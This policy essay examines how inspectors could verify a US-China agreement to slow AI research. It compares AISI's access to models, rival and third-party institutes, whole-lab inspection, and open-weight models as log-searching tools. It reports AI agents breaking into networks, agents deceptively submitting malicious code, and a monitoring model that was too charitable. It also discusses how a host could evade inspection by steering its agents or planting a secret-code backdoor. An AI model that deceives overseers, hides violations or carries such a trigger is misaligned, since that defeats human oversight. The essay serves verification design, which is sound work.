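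Access did not return on equal terms. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it gave the model only to a set of American organisations. AISI did not receive it, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI did not have access. He added that no other organisation outside the United States had access either, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as soon as possible.

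Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico cited an unnamed senior American official and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. British ministers never publicly confirmed a wider loss of access.

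It is less certain that the request is why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the request as the cause. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports only that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request. The date of the request is not public, and Politico's report appeared about three weeks after the model's launch.

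On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed its decision. Spokespeople for Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions about this, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1.

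When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he was confident that the tests would go ahead but said that anyone who relies on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit). Neither government appears to have published terms that would prevent another interruption.

Access has continued since then, at least to OpenAI's models. According to Diario TI, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release. Four days is a short time to study a new model, so an institute needs to have its tests ready before it gets access.

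### The American security argument

The senior official gave Politico a plausible reason for the request: the White House wanted to review new models and secure American systems before foreign partners received the models. AI agents from American laboratories had already broken into outside organisations during tests. In the same week as Politico's report, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

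The Zero Energy results, published later, make this concern more concrete. A model with its safeguards off broke into a network that specialists had hardened, typically for less than $200 a run. Testers need models with their safeguards off, so each foreign institute that receives one becomes another target for thieves. A few weeks' notice could also help defenders. Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's cyber security centre, expects open-weight models to have similar abilities during 2027.

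This is a better argument for a short delay than for excluding allies until the product is on sale. Britain has systems to protect too, and two government pilot projects there used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. The American official also told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the United States had the same policy for every new frontier model. This broader reason would justify withholding even a model with no dangerous abilities. The policy would be consistent with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra only if American officials had reviewed that model first, and no public account establishes whether they did.

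Foreign partners also have little idea how long an American review takes. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story reposted by HeadTopics.

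An interruption in access would disrupt an inspection equally whether Washington's reasons were justified or political. If AISI had been helping to inspect an American laboratory that September, it would have lacked Anthropic's newest model, though it would still have had older models and some new ones from other companies.

### Whether either rival would accept the other side's findings

China would probably not accept AISI as a neutral judge of American laboratories. AISI needs the companies' cooperation, and apparently the US government's consent, to test the newest American models, so Chinese officials might expect it to avoid findings that could put this access at risk. There is some evidence against this. When AISI published Zero Energy, it announced that two of OpenAI's models could break into a well-defended network. But AISI did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a rule, and some customers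 would take the result as a recommendation. Nobody has yet seen how AISI would act if it found that a company supplying it with models had broken a rule.

Washington would have at least as much difficulty relying on a Chinese institute. A government that hesitated to let British scientists test a new model would hardly let Chinese scientists test it, and it would dismiss any findings they reached without access. It would also suspect a Chinese state agency of overlooking violations in China.

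The American institute would have the same problem in Beijing. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. The institute has also stopped publishing its research. Some critics fear that officials will change or suppress its findings to please the industry, while supporters expect closer ties to the president to bring it more influence and money. Even if the supporters are right, China would treat the institute's findings as the opinion of the US government.

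### Pairing an American institute with a Chinese one

The parties could accept and make use of each institute's bias toward its own country. The United States and the Soviet Union did this when they sent inspectors to each other's missile factories.

Suppose a Chinese institute tests the declared American models and the American institute tests the Chinese ones, on sealed machines at a site the verification body runs. Each institute has a motive to search hard for any abilities the other country's laboratories have hidden. If the Chinese institute reports that an American model completed a research project without help, it has to hand over the instructions and settings it used. The American institute then repeats the run several times while the verification body watches. Both governments can see whether the model succeeds again, so neither has to trust the other.

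A report that a model lacks an ability cannot be confirmed this way. But it would be more believable from a rival than from the institute of the model's own country, because the rival would have a strong motive to find the ability. Two rivals could still both miss it if they lacked the skill to draw out what a very capable model can do.

The arrangement would work less well for the second rule of the running example, because the two institutes may still disagree after repeating an analysis of the logs. Even in the network's exercise, where the participants had no conflict with one another, human judges sometimes disagreed about whether an agent's actions were harmful. For this rule, the parties would need to agree on many examples of permitted and prohibited work before inspections began. They would also need a way to settle the remaining disputes.

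Security would be another obstacle. The sealed machine could stop the Chinese institute from copying an American model's weights, but the test records can themselves be dangerous. The Zero Energy agents invented new ways to attack a network, and anyone who reads a full record of such a run can learn from it. The paired institutes could test only for research abilities, not hacking, but those records might still reveal useful research methods.

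The two countries could try the method at little expense by inviting a Chinese institute to join one of the network's exercises. The exercise could use public benchmarks and open-weight models, as the 2025 hacking tests did, so no laboratory would have to reveal anything. Both institutes would run the same tests and compare the raw records to see how much their methods differ. This would fit the US-China dialogue's aim of sharing testing practice, but the network's other members would also have to agree.

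### Britain, Australia or Singapore as a third party

A country outside the rivalry could settle disputes between the two institutes or carry out the tests itself. Britain has come closest to offering to do this. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" and help draw up a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. During the same trip he promoted AISI for a leading role in AI regulation and safety. On 30 November he promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda when Britain takes over its presidency in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

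Burnham was offering to broker rules, which a government can do without being a neutral inspector. Neutrality matters more for an inspector, who may have to announce that a party has broken an agreement, than for a broker, whose proposals the parties are free to reject. Trump's opposition to worldwide regulation makes even the broker's role uncertain. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, has called Britain the best country to lead on global AI regulation, although his company would be subject to the rules.

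Australia would have strengths and weaknesses similar to Britain's. It helped run the network's hacking tests, and the intrusion into its government website gives it a reason to want effective inspections. But it too is an American ally without a leading AI developer. If the US government withheld a model from both countries, Australia could not replace the access Britain had lost.

China might find Singapore easier to accept because Singapore is not a treaty ally of the United States. Singapore's institute also ran the tests for leaks and fraud in all nine languages, including Mandarin, and coordinated the work of institutes from several continents. Singapore would still need to obtain American and Chinese models, and both governments could pressure it, since it is a small state that trades heavily with each.

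The parties could borrow a method from commercial arbitration. Each rival would nominate one institute, and the two institutes would choose a third. For example, the United States might pick Britain's institute, China might pick one from a country it trusted, and those two might agree on Singapore's. If a finding required the support of two of the three, neither rival could block it through its nominee alone. A rival could still stop an investigation by cutting off the models that all three institutes used, unless the treaty guaranteed the supply or the institutes held their own copies.

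Such a panel would also need much more money than national institutes now have. AISI receives roughly $80 million a year, if the Associated Press's comparison is right. Having a frontier model read the logs of 10,000 AI agents would cost an estimated $146 million a year, and even all of AISI's funding would cover only a little over half of that. The treaty parties would have to pay for the inspections, preferably through fixed contributions that neither rival could withhold during a dispute.

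LBC reports that Narayan has argued Britain should develop more of its own technology to have a greater say over AI. A British frontier laboratory would make AISI less dependent on American companies. But the verification body might then have to inspect that laboratory, and both rivals could question whether AISI was still a disinterested third party.

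## Inspecting with the company's own AI or with openly released models

Britain's institute lost access to a new American model because it relied on someone else to supply the model. A verification body could avoid this problem by using the AI systems that a laboratory already runs on its premises, or by downloading an open-weight model and running it on the body's own machines.

### Whole-lab inspection

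*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes the first approach as part of a larger scheme. Choussat and Khoja work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Under their "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would enter each other's frontier laboratories. They could examine offices and data centres, question staff, and read (but not alter) internal messages, worklogs, code and records of chip use. The laboratories would not have to build much for this because, according to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments.

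The second rule in the running example limits automated AI research. To check it, inspectors would start with the jobs that used the most computation and ask whether each was meant to make AI more capable. The agreement could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, or forbid them to start training runs, and inspectors could use the same records to check compliance. To find hidden projects, the two governments would get production and sales records from the main chip makers and compare them with the chips at declared sites. They would also check satellite images and electricity data.

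Choussat and Khoja suggest, in a single sentence of their essay, that inspectors "might direct a company's own AI agents, or trusted external AIs" to search the records for possible violations, which people would then review. They do not explain how inspectors would check the company's agents or who would decide whether an outside AI was trustworthy. But people could not read all the records unaided, so the scheme depends on either the company's agents or outside AIs.

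### The claim that no new technology is needed

Choussat and Khoja argue that inspections could begin without any new inventions. Sceptics of a slowdown reply that states would accept monitoring only if it protected their secrets, and that equipment able to do so against a determined government is years away. Whole-lab inspection avoids the need for such equipment by giving up most of the protection for secrets.

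It is therefore compatible with Harack and colleagues' finding that states could verify some AI agreements with existing hardware but would have to invest heavily to verify others. Amodo, by contrast, sees verification technology as what would let the United States and China slow down without naively trusting each other. The dispute is mostly about how much secrecy the two governments would give up, and only partly about what the technology can do.

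Scher and Thiergart rate some parts of the scheme, interviews and whistleblower programmes, as highly feasible within a year. Permanent inspectors are already normal in some industries. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator stations two resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without federal inspectors on site. But those inspectors work for the host country's own government. For foreign inspectors, the draft treaty allows for less physical access at more sensitive sites and more reliance on automated methods, which is almost the reverse of whole-lab inspection.

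Negotiations could also take longer than any technical work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed for more than a decade before states agreed on a template for its inspection agreements.

### The answer on trade secrets

Choussat and Khoja argue that foreign states can already steal the secrets companies fear inspections would expose. Employees move between laboratories, publish research and describe breakthroughs on internal message boards. A government can also bribe or coerce insiders, or break into the company's computers. They think a country that raced ahead would soon lose its methods to its rival, so inspections would not change much.

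Theft and inspection differ more than this argument implies. An inspector could read the whole record in order, with the host's permission, while a spy usually gets fragments, often late, and risks arrest. The difference would grow if laboratories improved their security.

Companies may also resist inspection, regardless of their governments' views. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The paper advises states to inspect only the largest data centres and to design inspections to protect trade secrets.

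Choussat and Khoja's main precedent is nuclear arms control, in which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads for more than two decades. Someone who reads an AI laboratory's worklogs for a year could learn a great deal about how to train its next model, whereas counting warheads does not teach an inspector how to build one.

The scheme seems to have attracted little published criticism. One reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* objected that classified sites would be closed to inspectors and that national security agencies would resist giving up an advantage. A defender replied that governments can find large groups of chips without knowing what the chips are doing, and that refusing to admit inspectors would justify sabotage. The defender compared this to uranium enrichment plants,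 where states can use coercion up to and including destroying the site. However, sabotage between the United States and China could start the kind of conflict the agreement was supposed to prevent.

Using the company's own AI could reduce the leakage, although Choussat and Khoja do not make this argument. If the agents searched the records on the company's computers and showed inspectors only the suspicious entries, the inspectors would read much less, but the company would control what they saw.

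### OpenAI's model as an investigator's tool

The inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing to a real test of this arrangement. OpenAI gave the three outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' actions and reasoning, and free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyse them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If all 1,300 averaged two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute during working hours would need about 70 years to read them all. The investigators had six days and used about $400,000 worth of computing.

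Sol made mistakes that were hard to notice. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and in another task it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked it to find transcripts in which agents had disguised their commands, it found 96 but missed others, including those of the agent that had set up the attackers' message board.

It was also too charitable. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, but Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too alarming, because other agents had approved it.

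About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on Sol. The investigators saw no sign that Sol lied in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. LessWrong readers discussing the *Brief independent investigation* criticised the choice of Sol. They also asked whether the team could have used Anthropic's Claude or an open-weight model instead, which METR's report does not settle.

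OpenAI controlled more than the choice of model. It selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and provided a broader set only after the investigators questioned how complete the first set was. Its safety filters blocked some of their analysis of hacking until OpenAI switched the filters off. It also limited how fast they could use Sol, eventually raising the cap from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It did not let them run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, a model that it said was closed to its own researchers too.

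METR considered OpenAI cooperative, and most of these decisions went in the investigators' favour. A host in a treaty dispute could use the same powers to slow or narrow a search. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has argued that independent investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Whole-lab inspection would give inspectors direct access to records and staff, but the host would still control the model used to search the records.

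### Planting known violations

A dishonest host could hide violations without deleting any records, by instructing its agents to treat certain projects as routine or by giving the inspectors a weaker model than it uses itself. Inspectors could check for this by mixing planted violations in with the real records, as they would with a lent model.

If inspectors plant 30 records of prohibited research and the tool finds all of them, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses less than about 10 per cent of such records. A tool with a 10 per cent miss rate would find all 30 only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). If the tool misses one of the 30, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 15 per cent. To lower the limit to 5 per cent, inspectors would need to plant about 60 records and the tool would have to find them all. These limits apply only to violations like those planted.

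The host could also recognise the planted records. Inspectors with read-only access to the company's archive would have to add these records to a copy. A search tool connected to the archive could then look up each record, find that 30 did not exist there, report those 30 and omit the real violations. Inspectors could prevent this by running the tool on a computer with no connection to the archive. Alternatively, a few employees could secretly stage a small prohibited experiment, which would leave genuine records. But they would have to hide it from their colleagues and perhaps from their own government.

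### Repeating searches and reading random samples

Inspectors could also check the records that the host's AI has cleared. In a hypothetical example, the AI clears 10,000 batches of records each month, and 20 of those batches contain violations. People read a random 100 batches and recognise every violation in them. A different model searches a random 500 and detects 80 per cent of the violations in them.

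| Monthly check | Chance of finding at least one violation in a month | Chance over three months |
|---|---|---|
| People read 100 batches | 18% | 45% |
| Another model searches 500 batches | 56% | 91% |
| Both | 64% | 95% |

A single confirmed omission would also give inspectors reason to doubt everything else the tool had cleared. They would still have to find out whether the host had caused the omission or the model had made a mistake. Even a model the host had not tampered with would eventually fail this check if it missed a few violations, so the agreement would need to set a tolerable error rate in advance.

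Random sampling suits the running example's second rule because a laboratory that hands its research over to AI would break the rule repeatedly. It is much less useful for catching a single violation, because if only one batch contained it, the second model would have a 4 per cent chance of finding it and the human readers a 1 per cent chance. Counting chip-hours is a better way to detect an undeclared training run.

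Inspectors can also use samples to find gaps in the records. METR's team picked 100 random messages from the attackers' message board and looked for the agents that had written them. They found enough to conclude that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Inspectors could similarly pick random jobs from a data centre's records of chip use and check that each has a matching experiment log.

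Inspecting with the host's AI is feasible because it is already on the site, it can be as capable as the systems under inspection, and no weights have to leave the company. The host would worry little about leaks, but the other country would have little reason to believe a clean result without the checks above. The arrangement is not independent, because the party under inspection always supplies the tool. Inspectors could treat withdrawal of the tool as a breach of the agreement, but they would still need a second model that the host could not switch off.

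### How far open-weight models lag behind

An open-weight model could provide that second opinion or do the whole search. Its main disadvantage is that it lags behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match the earlier scores of closed ones. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

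Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the leading open-weight model on hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, was six to seven months behind.

Public tests may also overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on LessWrong, found that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applied to Raschka's figure, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about six months behind. Private tests are probably the better guide for inspectors, because the logs they plant would also be new to the model.

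Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the lag could grow to as much as nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American laboratories have made their models harder to distil. If so, American efforts to slow Chinese laboratories would also leave international inspectors with an older model.

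None of these comparisons measured how well a model reads a laboratory's logs, and the lag depends on the task. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. But Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on a broad index on which the leading closed model scored 65. The comparisons also leave out unreleased models that laboratories use internally, so an open-weight model could be further behind the agents whose work it has to judge than the published figures suggest.

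### Who makes them and whether the supply will last

Nearly all of the largest and most capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk described in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The Chinese government supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, including through a state fund of about $8 billion. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. American officials who used one of these models to look for Chinese violations would therefore be relying on a Chinese product.

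Inspectors might not be allowed to bring a Chinese model into American laboratories. In July 2026, the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models. Under a ban, inspectors would need either an exemption or a model from another country. Alternatives include Amazon's Ergo, Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling from the United States, and Mistral's Large 4 from France.

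The verification body can keep any model it has already downloaded, but the model's maker can stop publishing new ones. Meta moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark. Moonshot AI tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen model. RedMonk found that companies are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons. Treaty parties could pay one or more makers to keep publishing, which would cost far less than training a frontier model themselves. A maker could still give up the payments and stop publishing, so the parties would do well to fund companies in several countries.

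### Running and adapting an open-weight model

An inspectorate could run a model of Kimi K3's class in a small data centre, though RedMonk considers Kimi K3 too large to run locally. Alibaba's largest Qwen model, for example, has 2.4 trillion parameters, which take up 2.4 terabytes at one byte each. Thirteen chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each could hold the weights, and running the model would take some more memory. Reading every log from a large laboratory would take far more chips, but repeating a 5 per cent sample would take only a twentieth as many.

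During the July attack, Hugging Face used GLM, an open-weight model, after closed models' built-in safeguards blocked its requests for help. METR's investigators had a similar problem and had to wait for OpenAI to remove its filters. A verification body that ran its own model would not need anyone's permission to analyse records of dangerous work.

Adapting the model would require engineers and many records of research that the parties had agreed to classify as permitted or prohibited. The engineers would train the model on some of these records, test it on the rest, and build software to divide long logs into pieces and trace a project across them. They would have to repeat much of this work for each new model.

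Open-weight models are probably technically skilled enough to be worth adapting. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 could turn published but not yet released security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. That skill is also a reason to isolate the inspectors' machine from the host's network.

### What public weights can and cannot prove

Both countries could download the same weights, confirm with a hash that the inspectors use an identical copy, and test it as often as they liked. Their researchers could also study the model's internal workings as it processed artificial logs. A Chinese model could not send American records to its maker if it ran on a machine with no outside connection. The host would still have to limit what the inspectors took away, for instance by using a sealed environment.

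Publishing a model's weights does not prove that the model is trustworthy. Its maker could train it to overlook any record that contains a secret code. A code of 12 letters and digits has about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 150,000 years. Researchers might find signs of the code inside the model, but no known method does this reliably.

The danger is greatest when the maker is also the host, since Moonshot AI could write such a code into its own logs. Inspectors should therefore not rely on Kimi alone to inspect Moonshot AI. If they used Ergo instead, the lag would be 177 days rather than 93, by Raschka's measure.

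If the inspectors use an openly released model, a laboratory can also use it to practise disguising violations. The verification body could make this harder by adapting the model in secret, giving the parties a hash of the adapted version before the inspection and publishing its weights afterwards. The laboratory could not practise on that version in advance, but both countries could later check which model the inspectors had used and test it for bias. The body would then need a newly adapted version for the next inspection. It could also prepare several models and choose one at random on the day, so that a laboratory could rely on a disguise only if it worked against all of them.

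An open-weight model makes the body more independent than any borrowed model would, because the body holds its own copy and can use it to finish investigating any party, including the model's maker. If the body can pay for chips and engineers and the host lets it bring in its machine, it can use such a model now to read logs, though perhaps not to test a stronger model's hidden abilities. Getting countries to trust the model is harder, because each can examine the other's model but cannot rule out hidden behaviour.
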